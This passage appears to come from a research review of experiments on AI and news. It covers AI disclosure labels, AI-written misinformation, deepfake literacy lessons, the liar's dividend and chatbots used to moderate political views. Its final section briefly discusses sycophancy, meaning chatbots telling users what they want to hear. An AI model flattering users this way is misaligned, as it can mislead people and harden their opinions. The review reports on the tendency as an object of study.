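Labels could increase or reduce polarisation if one political camp discounted AI-written arguments more than the other did. The lack of an effect on persuasion held across political parties, which supports neither possibility. Older people, however, tended to react more negatively to the AI label. Altay and Gilardi, and Morosoli and colleagues, recorded their participants' political leanings but used them as control variables and did not measure polarisation as an outcome.

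### True and false science posts

In an experiment on Chinese social media posts, AI labels lowered belief in true posts and raised belief in false ones. Researchers showed 433 people eight short posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of Weibo posts. Half were accurate and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The researchers randomly chose which posts carried a red notice that software had detected AI-generated content.

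The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the drop was larger among participants with more negative attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that the notice made false claims seem objective, because people associate machines with impartial facts, but made true explanations seem to lack human expertise. They also note that attitudes to AI tend to be more favourable in China than in the West.

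A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pretest to select only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false ones that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. Uncertain readers who moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale would therefore rate the accurate posts lower and the false ones higher, even if nobody thought AI was objective. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

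The Chinese study also did not test political news, where readers may have loyalties that they do not have on topics such as washing vegetables. By contrast, in Altay and Gilardi's experiment on news headlines, the label lowered belief in both true and false items. The Chinese result is a reason to test labels separately on true and false content before introducing them, but it does not show that labels make political falsehoods more believable.

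### From the article to the outlet and the press

Toff and Simon asked readers about the outlet as well as the article. They gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the son of the then president. The byline named Intelligent Press, a made-up outlet. Some participants also saw a notice that the outlet had used AI to generate the article.

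Participants' average trust in the outlet was 5.9 out of 10 without the notice and 5.5 with it, a difference of a little under 0.2 SD. The notice hardly changed their ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness, so they thought less of the outlet for publishing AI-written news, not because they doubted the article. The story's topic made little difference, although the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

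The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work. Among people who distrust journalists, trust in the outlet stayed about the same with the label, although Toff and Simon had expected this group to welcome news made by a machine. Trust in the news differs sharply between supporters of the two main parties in the United States, so labels might narrow that gap slightly by lowering trust on the more trusting side, but this is only an inference from the pattern.

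Readers could judge Intelligent Press by only one article. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested a real outlet. They showed 2,870 British adults an article from The Conversation, an academic-led news site, about Donald Trump's use of the National Guard during protests in California. The article carried either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating the image's origin. Participants could then sign up for the outlet's newsletter.

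The share who signed up ranged from 36.5 to 39.3 per cent across the four groups, with no significant difference between them. The sample was large enough to rule out average changes of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but not smaller ones.

Participants were poor at recognising the AI image. Of those who saw it without a label, 46 per cent said AI had made it, and 47 per cent of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said the same about the photograph. The AI label raised the figure for the AI image only to 52 per cent.

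Adena and colleagues then compared people who had identified their image correctly with those who had not. Sign-ups were about 10 points lower with the AI image than with the photograph among people who were right, and about 10 points higher among people who were wrong. In other words, people who believed that the image was real signed up more often than those who believed that AI had made it, whichever image they had seen.

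The researchers could not establish whether recognising an AI image causes readers to refuse the newsletter, because they asked about the image after the sign-up decision and could not assign people's beliefs at random. Someone who already disliked the outlet might refuse its newsletter and also suspect the outlet of using AI.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Participants who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet's quality, including its accuracy and trustworthiness, lower than those who saw the credited photograph. Toff and Simon found a similar penalty for an invented outlet. In this experiment, which used a real outlet, sign-ups did not measurably fall. Some readers thought the label applied to more than the picture. One wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

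To test whether a loss of trust in one outlet could extend to the press as a whole, Altay and Gilardi asked participants how much they trusted the news and journalists. In both experiments, people who had seen AI labels reported about the same trust as people who had not. The labels also did not change ratings of the unlabelled headlines beside them.

These experiments measured only short-term effects. The first took about six minutes, and its headlines named no outlet that readers could blame. Seeing labels on a familiar newspaper for months might have a different effect. A longer study could follow that newspaper's regular readers and also ask them how much they trust its rivals. The experiments so far show that a label can make readers trust the outlet somewhat less, but not that it damages trust in the press generally.

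### The disclosure dilemma

More than 80 per cent of Toff and Simon's participants said that news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, yet participants trusted the outlet less when it did so. Toff and Simon call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure". An outlet that does not disclose its use of AI avoids this loss of trust as long as nobody finds out. Graefe and Bohlken had warned in 2020 that findings like theirs might lead news organisations to hide their use of automation.

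Studies find fairly consistently that labelling news as made by AI reduces trust, but the effect is small and outlets may be able to reduce it. When Toff and Simon added links to the reports on which the AI had based its story, the label reduced trust only a little. Altay and Gilardi's definitions had a similar effect by making clear that a journalist was involved. However, their participants read the definition twice and answered a question about it, which is more attention than most people give to a label on a phone. If outlets call fully automated articles "AI-assisted" to avoid losing trust, readers will also have good reason to distrust that label.

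The case against hiding the use of AI rests more on argument than on evidence. Morosoli and colleagues warn that readers may feel manipulated if outlets leave AI content unlabelled, but their experiment did not test this, because every participant saw a label naming either AI or a journalist. The AI label did not make people feel more manipulated than the journalist label did, but people who learn that an outlet has misled them may react differently.

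None of the experiments described here hid the use of AI, revealed it to readers and then measured their trust again. The nearest evidence comes from the newsletter experiment, in which some readers suspected that AI had made an unlabelled image. Readers who believed this thought less of the outlet, and a label softened their judgement only slightly. An outlet might therefore lose little more trust when readers notice undisclosed AI than when it tells them. But those readers only privately suspected one picture, so the result may not apply to a newspaper caught passing off AI-written articles as its reporters' work, which would face hostile coverage from its rivals and perhaps have to apologise.

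A rough calculation shows why that measurement matters. Suppose that a label lowers trust in an outlet by 0.4 points out of 10, as it did for Intelligent Press, and that concealing the use of AI lowers trust only if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, concealment leads to a greater expected loss of trust only if exposure would lower trust by more than 4 points. If the chance is 50 per cent, a drop of more than 0.8 points is enough. An outlet that hides AI in hundreds of articles gives its staff, readers and rivals more opportunities to find out, and exposure of one article may cast doubt on all the others. The calculation covers only the outlet's reputation, not readers' interest in knowing who or what wrote their news.

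Outlets are also not entirely free to choose whether their use of AI is disclosed. Meta, Google and TikTok have introduced labels for AI-generated media, and a law that California passed in September 2024 includes requirements for "clear, conspicuous" disclosure of AI-generated images, video and audio. A platform may label a publisher's pictures even if the publisher would prefer no label, and the general wording does not explain what its journalists did.

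## Experiments on awareness of AI-made falsehoods

People who spread AI-made falsehoods seldom label them, so readers usually have to judge them without knowing their origin. In experiments, readers believe AI-written falsehoods about as much as human-written ones. Reminding people that AI fakes exist can make them slightly more doubtful of both accurate and false news. Subscribers to a German newspaper who took a quiz on AI images trusted the paper a little less afterwards but visited it more.

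### AI-written and human-written falsehoods

The largest comparison, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each participant saw eight short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine, four true and four false. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written half of each set and made the pictures, but participants learned this only at the end.

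Participants rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale. True items averaged 2.60 and false ones 2.15. AI-written items averaged 2.40 and human-written ones 2.34, although the researchers had predicted that AI-written items would score lower. Participants rated false items "mostly" or "completely" real about a third of the time. Authorship made almost no difference to whether people would share an item. The pattern was similar across countries and political leanings, so there is no sign that AI-written falsehoods appealed more to one political side. However, all the items concerned one war, about which many Europeans already expect misinformation.

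Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, reached a similar conclusion from a June 2023 experiment with 801 people in Spain and 800 in Britain. They chose three false claims: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that Britain changed its citizen registry because of new dictionary definitions of man and woman, and that covid-19 vaccines created a new blood type. Human authors and ChatGPT each wrote articles that supported, opposed or neutrally reported these claims. Each participant rated three articles. The researchers report that authorship had no significant effect on trust.

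Their detailed results are less clear-cut. In an analysis of toxic language and clickbait headlines, participants trusted ChatGPT's non-toxic articles 0.35 points more than human ones, on a scale the paper describes as having seven points in one place and eight in another. The difference was statistically significant. ChatGPT's biggest advantage, about 1.3 points, was for articles opposing the claim that the vaccine alters blood type. Those articles were correct, so trusting them does not show that participants were deceived.

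Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people find AI-written or human-written falsehoods more believable. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) describes one by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people recognised false tweets slightly better when a person had written them than when GPT-3 had (scores of 0.92 and 0.89). Stefkovics and Gere cite an American experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues in which people found AI-written fake news about covid-19 less accurate than human-written fake news. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may be more convincing.

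The evidence on video is similar. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* reports two randomised experiments with professionally made deepfakes. Many viewers believed the deepfakes, but no more than they believed other kinds of fake media. This agrees with the finding by Hameleers and colleagues that reviewers cite. If AI makes falsehoods more harmful, it is more likely because people can produce them easily and in large numbers than because each one is unusually persuasive.

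### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested how newspaper readers react to discovering how hard AI images are to spot. They worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at SZ.

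Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the SZ invited subscribers by email, and 1 per cent of its website visitors through a pop-up window, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 16,195 were subscribers. Chance decided which of two quizzes each person received:

- The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI image. Participants had to say whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither.
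- The current-affairs quiz showed the same real photographs, this time next to the genuine originals of the AI images. Participants had to say in which countries the pictures came from.

Both groups spent about four minutes studying news pictures, so the main difference was that one group had to think about AI. The AI quiz was also much harder. Participants who took it answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, while the other group answered 88 per cent of theirs correctly.

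People who took the AI quiz became about 0.3 SD more concerned about misinformation than the other group. They also reported slightly less trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including the SZ. Yet over the next three days they visited the SZ's pages about 2.5 per cent more often. After five months, the share who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning roughly a third fewer had cancelled.

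### How large the fall in trust was

Trust in the SZ fell by 0.019 points on a scale with a maximum of 3. The answers had an SD of 0.334, so this is a fall of about 0.06 SD. When Toff and Simon told readers that an invented outlet used AI, trust in that outlet fell about three times as much. The table applies the same conversion to the other sources in Campante and colleagues' survey.

| Source | Average trust (maximum 3) | Change after the AI quiz | SD of answers | Change in SDs |
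|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.90 | −0.019 | 0.334 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | −0.023 | 0.458 | −0.05 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.79 | −0.049 | 0.755 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.74 | −0.047 | 0.703 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.472 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.24 | −0.031 | 0.482 | −0.06 |

Trust in the SZ and trust in Bild fell by nearly the same number of standard deviations. In raw points, trust in the SZ fell less than half as much, but answers about the SZ also varied much less, so the smaller fall may not mean that readers made an exception for their own newspaper.

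Participants' answers varied little because average trust in the SZ was already close to the top of the scale, so most participants must have given the highest answer. A reader whose trust slipped from complete to strong may still have given that answer, in which case the survey did not record the change. Because the answers were so close together, the standard deviation was small, which makes the fall look larger when it is expressed in standard deviations. The recorded fall is equivalent to one reader in fifty moving down by one point.

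The overall fall in trust differs between versions of the study. Campante and colleagues' 2025 working paper, which has the same title, reports a fall of 0.1 SD, while their July 2026 presentation reports 0.05 SD. The two figures may describe different measures. In the presentation, trust in individual sources fell by 0.04 to 0.07 SD, while an index of all six fell by 0.037 points, or about 0.09 SD (the index has an SD of 0.397). People's average answers across the six sources vary less than their answers about a single source, so a similar change in points is larger in SDs.

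The working paper reports that subscriber retention rose by 1.1 per cent, while the presentation gives 1.1 percentage points in its text and 1.2 in its table. These figures are almost equivalent because more than 96 per cent of subscribers stayed. Both versions report a 2.5 per cent rise in visits.

### How reliable the changes in behaviour are

The results on behaviour are less certain than those on attitudes, because the researchers could match only about 6,000 participants to browsing and subscription records. In a sample of that size, a 1.2-point difference in retention amounts to about 37 subscribers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. The increase in visits also shrank, from 0.11 a day over the first three days, when the average was 4.7, to 0.03 a day between days 16 and 20. After the fifth day, chance could explain the difference in each period.

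Frequent readers accounted for the increase, while light readers visited no more often than the comparison group. Visits also rose more among people who found the AI quiz hard, which fits the idea that difficulty spotting fakes sent them back to the newspaper, but these people may also differ in other ways. The researchers present this comparison as preregistered, but the public registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), mentions how well people did on the quiz, which is a related but different measure.

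Campante and colleagues tested several other explanations. People who took the AI quiz did not read more articles about AI, and the extra visits did not come from links on social media. Excluding visits to the newspaper's surveys made little difference. The quiz did not change how much participants said they would pay for a subscription, even though fewer of them cancelled.

The sample also limits what the experiment can show about the wider public, because nearly all participants already paid for the SZ and about half were 60 or older. People who distrust quality newspapers might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news altogether. The experiment provides evidence on trust but not yet on polarisation, because the researchers have not reported whether supporters of different parties reacted differently. They list this as their next question.

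### Why demand can rise as trust falls

beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes Campante's starting point, which was that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". He and his colleagues turned this idea into a simple economic model. Readers want accurate information, and every outlet gives them a noisy signal of the truth. The noise in an outlet's reports is their variance, which measures how widely they scatter around what really happened. The noisier the outlet, the lower the demand for it.

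Generative AI adds the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet that does nothing about it. A trustworthy outlet can reduce this noise to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1, for example by checking pictures before printing them. Suppose a careful newspaper starts with a variance of 2, a careless rival starts with 4, and Δ is 4.

| | Newspaper's noise | Rival's noise | Rival's noise relative to the newspaper's |
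|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| AI adds 4 to both | 6 | 8 | 1.3 times |
| The newspaper limits its increase to 1 (α = 0.25) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 times |

If neither outlet checks for fakes, the newspaper loses much of its relative advantage, and readers have less reason to pay for it. If the newspaper does check, it is still noisier than before, so readers are right to trust it a little less. But its rival has deteriorated far more, which makes the newspaper a better choice than it used to be. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that readers compare outlets by the ratio of their noise.)

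The model depends on readers knowing which outlets check their reporting well. If they cannot tell, a careful newspaper pays for checking and still loses trust like the others. The SZ's readers may have known, or at least believed, that their newspaper was careful, but their survey answers do not show a clear shift in its favour. Measured in standard deviations, trust in the SZ fell about as much as trust in most of the other sources. The rise in visits is therefore consistent with the model but does not confirm its explanation. The quiz may also have made people more interested in the news or reminded them why they subscribed.

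### Later evidence from the same newspaper

Campante and colleagues also report a February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people, which found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six sources. The survey was large enough to detect a rise in concern as big as the one in 2025. However, trust in the SZ averaged 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no variation to study. The presentation lists the survey under longer-run outcomes but omits when participants took the quiz, so the result could mean that the effect fades or that it did not recur in new people.

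A larger trial could help settle how readers behave. In *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues registered an experiment with about 150,000 SZ subscribers. One group received an email with a link to an article and quiz on how to recognise deepfake videos, another received an email with a link to a different SZ article, and the rest received no email. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025 but contains no results. The main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so the results may not show whether trust changed.

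### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of AI fakes can also help people with something to hide. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim, one that played on general uncertainty about what is true and one that blamed political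 opponents.

| How participants learned of the incident | Effect on support when the claim played on uncertainty | Effect on support when the claim blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Video, February 2021 | None detected | None detected |
| Video, November 2022 | None detected | +0.14 SD |

Politicians' claims that a story about them was fake increased their support when the story was a written report. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a claim that it was fake. Only one of four tests found a gain in support when the story was on video. Wording may explain part of the difference, because the politician had to allege that someone had deepfaked the video but only had to deny the written story.

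These results may understate how well the tactic works against video now. The one successful claim against video came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger and more people knew about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022. Since then, AI tools that make realistic video have become widely available, so a politician who dismisses a genuine video as fake may sound more plausible.

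How much of the gain, if any, depends on AI or fake news is less clear, since politicians denied scandals long before either was a common worry. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim that played on uncertainty with an apology and a plain denial. The claim produced 0.10 SD more support than the apology, but its 0.06 SD advantage over the plain denial could be due to chance.

The effects on polarisation were modest. When politicians blamed their opponents for a written story, support rose by 0.28 SD among members of their own party and 0.17 SD among members of the other party, which widened the gap between them. Among participants who paid attention, however, chance could explain the difference between the two increases. The experiments also measured support for one politician, not feelings towards the parties.

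The claims had no detectable effect on trust in the media compared with silence. Compared with an apology, trust was 0.12 SD lower after the claims and 0.09 SD lower after a plain denial, probably because an apology confirms that journalists got the story right. Each participant saw only one or two such incidents, and hearing the same accusation for years might reduce trust more. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate what the politician gains from the accusation, so journalists may be able to counter it.

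People can also dismiss genuine material as fake without a politician prompting them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, calls such material a "perceived AI deepfake". In a war, people could doubt evidence of atrocities as well as embarrassing remarks.

### Warnings and lessons about AI fakes

General warnings about AI's abilities do not seem to help people tell true news from false. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art with AI, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four false, had happened.

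People who had seen the disinformation video were more likely to call an item fake, with odds 1.16 times those of people who had seen no video. If people would otherwise call half the items fake, that is a rise of about 4 percentage points. The effect was similar for true and false news, and the video did not make people better at telling them apart. Participants in every group did so only slightly better than chance.

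Even the increase in doubt is uncertain. It appeared when the researchers analysed individual answers, apparently treating each person's eight answers as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When they instead scored each person's tendency to answer "fake", the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The art video's effect was between the other two and statistically indistinguishable from either.

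Practical instruction looks more promising. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Feuerriegel et al., 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans: written tips, visual examples of telltale signs, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes deepfakes. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real images. Unlike the Canadian video, most of them gave people something to look for or practise.

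Such lessons may not keep working as fakes improve. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (2025), Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta tested 1,361 people in Switzerland, who struggled to recognise high-quality deepfakes from the visual features of ten-second clips. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* suggests that broad knowledge of politics and digital technology helps people spot fakes more than short prompts do. That knowledge takes years to acquire, and people who have it may also differ in other ways that help them.

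Resisting a misleading argument is also different from spotting an AI image. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied this resistance in two experiments with 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics. The article influenced people's views about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

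Some participants first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make things up. In both experiments, the warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them. The first experiment also tested ChatGPT's own notice that it "can make mistakes", which had no detectable effect either. Participants may have become suspicious of AI in general without knowing what was wrong with this article.

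In the second experiment, some participants instead read a short correction after the article. It said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence by 0.36 SD, compared with 0.25 SD for the advance warning, although the difference could be due to chance. Only participants who received both the warning and the correction ended up with views the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

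## Experiments on political conversations with chatbots

Chatbots can respond to each person's own objections, unlike warnings or corrections that are the same for everyone. In experiments, people who spent a few minutes with a chatbot that argued against them tended to end up with slightly more moderate policy views. Their feelings about political opponents changed less reliably, and those changes had mostly disappeared weeks later. Researchers built most of these chatbots to reduce polarisation, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary chatbots.

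### AI as a go-between

In an early experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) used AI to help people talk to each other. They recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one partner to reword messages before sending them. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged their right to a different view, or made the message more polite. People could ignore the suggestions but accepted two-thirds of them.

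The partners of people who saw at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without AI did. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' views on gun policy, and about 6 points more willing in chats that ran the full length. Opinions on gun laws changed no more than in the other chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

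### Counterargument

In later experiments, people talked with the LLM itself. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials in the United States. In the first, 811 people rated their view of American support for Ukraine on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). They then had six minutes to talk with a GPT-4o chatbot. With about half of them, the chatbot argued for the middle answer, keeping support at its current level, while it tried to make the rest more confident in the opinion they already held.

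| Chatbot's task | Liberals' average, before and after | Conservatives' average, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the middle answer | 4.70, 4.53 | 2.84, 2.95 | 1.86, 1.58 |
| Confirm the user's opinion | 4.77, 4.83 | 2.97, 2.99 | 1.80, 1.84 |

The chatbot that argued for the middle narrowed the gap by 15 per cent, while the one that confirmed people's opinions left it almost unchanged. A third of the people who heard arguments for the middle moved towards it, compared with 9 per cent of the other group. Their average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points more, and a difference between the groups remained a month later. They also said they better understood people with very different opinions, but they felt no warmer towards those people than the other group did and were no more likely to think they had moral values in common.

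These figures overstate what such a chatbot could do for the public as a whole. Walter excluded everyone who chose the middle answer at the start, and they were the majority. They could not have moved any closer to the middle, so including them would have cut the average effect by more than half. The middle answer was also the existing policy, keeping aid at its current level, and a chatbot that can persuade people to support that might also be able to persuade them to support ending aid.

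Walter's second trial, with 838 people, was about reducing immigration. Participants talked with a GPT-4o chatbot, talked with another participant who would earn a dollar for persuading them, or read a page of arguments. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same arguments to draw on. Participants' average distance from the middle of the seven-point scale fell by 0.14 points after the chatbot conversation, 0.24 after the text and 0.10 after the human conversation, though the last drop could be due to chance. In the main comparison, the differences between the three groups could also be due to chance.

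Every group in that trial received some form of persuasion, which makes these falls hard to interpret. Walter had again excluded people who started at the midpoint, so random changes in the remaining people's answers would, on average, move them closer to it.

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel describe two experiments from early 2025 with 1,035 American participants in total. The researchers asked participants for their opinions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy, and a GPT-4o-mini chatbot then argued against each participant's most extreme opinion. A comparison group chatted with it about firefighters instead.

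People who were given counterarguments moved towards the middle by almost 0.3 SD more than people who talked about firefighters, or roughly a third of a point on an 11-point scale. This estimate combines the two experiments, and in the first one alone the differences in policy views between the groups could be due to chance. The average movement across all participants was about 0.6 points, so the people who talked about firefighters must also have moved towards the middle. Similar drift could have affected Walter's second trial. Hruschka and Appel measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

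Counterarguments seem to moderate policy views, but they may not need to be delivered in a conversation. In Walter's study, a page of text worked about as well as the chatbot. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting people discuss it with the AI made it much more persuasive than a generic message. The messages moderated some people's opinions but had weaker and less consistent effects on respect for opponents.

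### Feeling listened to

In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the chatbot's manner made no difference to policy views but did affect how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. People who talked with this listening chatbot warmed towards their opponents by 0.23 SD more than the firefighter group and by 0.55 SD more than users of the blunt one. They were also more willing than the blunt chatbot's users to talk to a human opponent in future. The blunt chatbot seems to have made people feel colder towards their opponents, even though it moderated their opinions.

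A version of the chatbot that acknowledged people's views but asked no follow-up questions did not make their feelings warmer than the firefighter chat did, although only the first experiment tested this version. People who talked to the listening chatbot adopted its more open style during the conversation, but they did not keep it when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

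Feeling heard by a chatbot may improve people's attitudes towards political opponents only when the chatbot disagrees with them. In Walter's first trial, people felt that a chatbot that confirmed their opinions addressed their concerns better than one that argued with them, but they felt no warmer towards their opponents. In the second trial, the chatbot argued with everyone who talked to it, and participants rated it better than a human or a text at addressing their concerns. The chatbot group's agreement that opponents share their moral values rose by 2.9 points out of 100. Their warmth towards opponents also rose on a feeling thermometer, but this could be due to chance, and they gave opponents no more money in a game than the other groups did.

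People may also find opposing views easier to accept from AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people showed less animosity towards the other side when they believed an opposing message came from AI. The experiment used written messages, so it doesn't show whether the same happens in conversation.

### Breaking expectations about the parties

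Kim and colleagues varied their chatbot's party and its opinion separately, which let them test whether surprise reduces hostility. Each of their 1,983 American participants chose an issue and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot played a supporter of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The baseline was the chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion.

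A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant produced the largest change. It reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which averaged 47.5 points before the conversations, by 5.3 points compared with the baseline. Most of this came from warmer feelings towards the other party. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mainly because people became cooler towards their own party.

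Both chatbots also made the parties' positions on the issue seem closer together, by 9.6 and 4.6 points out of 100. None of the conversations measurably changed how extreme people's own opinions were.

Surprise does not explain all of the results, because a chatbot of the other party that disagreed, as people would expect, still reduced the difference in ratings by 3.0 points. Kim and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told the chatbot to stay civil, and the effect disappeared when they counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's opinion. Disagreement from a chatbot of the same party had an effect only on Democrats, whereas agreement from a chatbot of the other party had an effect on supporters of both parties.

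When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the groups no longer differed in their feelings. People whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own position on the issue, but no other effect lasted.

### Arguing for or against one's own view

Studies of classroom debates suggest that students become less polarised when they argue against their own opinion. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 527 Americans to defend their own view or the opposite one on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. 469 of them argued with a GPT-5.1 chatbot, which always took the other side, and the other 58 wrote an essay. The chatbot conversations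 typically lasted about 16 minutes.

With the chatbot, defending one's own view worked better than arguing the opposite. It narrowed the difference between people's ratings of those who agreed and those who disagreed with them by 0.21 SD more, and moved their opinions 0.20 SD further towards the other side. A likely reason is that people who defended their own view heard the chatbot argue against it, while those who argued the opposite heard an articulate defence of what they already believed. About one in six of those told to argue against their own view never did so, which probably made that exercise look less effective than it was.

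Whether the chatbot worked better than writing an essay is less certain, partly because so few people wrote one. Among people who defended their own view, the chatbot moved opinions 0.43 SD further than the essay did. It also softened feelings by 0.33 SD more, but that difference could be due to chance. Whether the chatbot was combative or cooperative made little difference to these people. Among those who argued against their own view, a cooperative chatbot softened feelings more than a combative one.

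Two weeks later, 350 people returned for a second session. Among those who had defended their own view, the difference in ratings had widened again. This session was about a new issue, such as expanding the Supreme Court, so it can't show whether people still felt warmer towards their opponents on the first issue, but it suggests that they didn't feel warmer towards political opponents in general.

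### Which conversations changed feelings

In two of the experiments, people's feelings about their political opponents changed but their policy views did not. In another, only their policy views changed. These results do not support the idea that people must agree more before they can dislike each other less.

| Conversation | Own policy views | Feelings about the other side | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
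| Two people, with AI rewordings (Argyle and colleagues) | No added change | More respect | No effect after about three months |
| Chatbot argues for the middle, Ukraine (Walter) | More moderate | Better understanding, no added warmth | Views still more moderate after a month |
| Blunt counterargument (Hruschka and Appel) | More moderate | Cooler than with the listening chatbot | None |
| Counterargument with listening (Hruschka and Appel) | More moderate | Warmer | None |
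| Chatbot of the other party agrees (Kim and colleagues) | No change | Warmer | No effect after a month |
| Participant defends own view (Zhu and colleagues) | Moved towards the other side | Smaller difference in ratings of the two sides | Difference wider again after two weeks, on a new issue |

Zhu and colleagues estimate that, even where opinions and feelings both changed, the change in opinions could account for only 15 per cent of the advantage in feelings that came from defending one's own view.

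### Chatbots that agree or take sides

Everyday chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which is the opposite of what most of these researchers asked their chatbots to do. This tendency, called sycophancy, could harden opinions, but the experiments that tested something like it have not found that a single conversation does so.

Among people whose opinions Walter's chatbot confirmed, 7 per cent moved away from the middle and 9 per cent moved towards it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. Compared with a non-political chat, the conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot could strengthen people's views.

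People who already hold a firm view have little room to move further towards the end of a survey scale, so a small hardening of their views would be easy to miss. A single conversation is also a weak test of how an assistant that agrees with someone every day for a year would affect their views.

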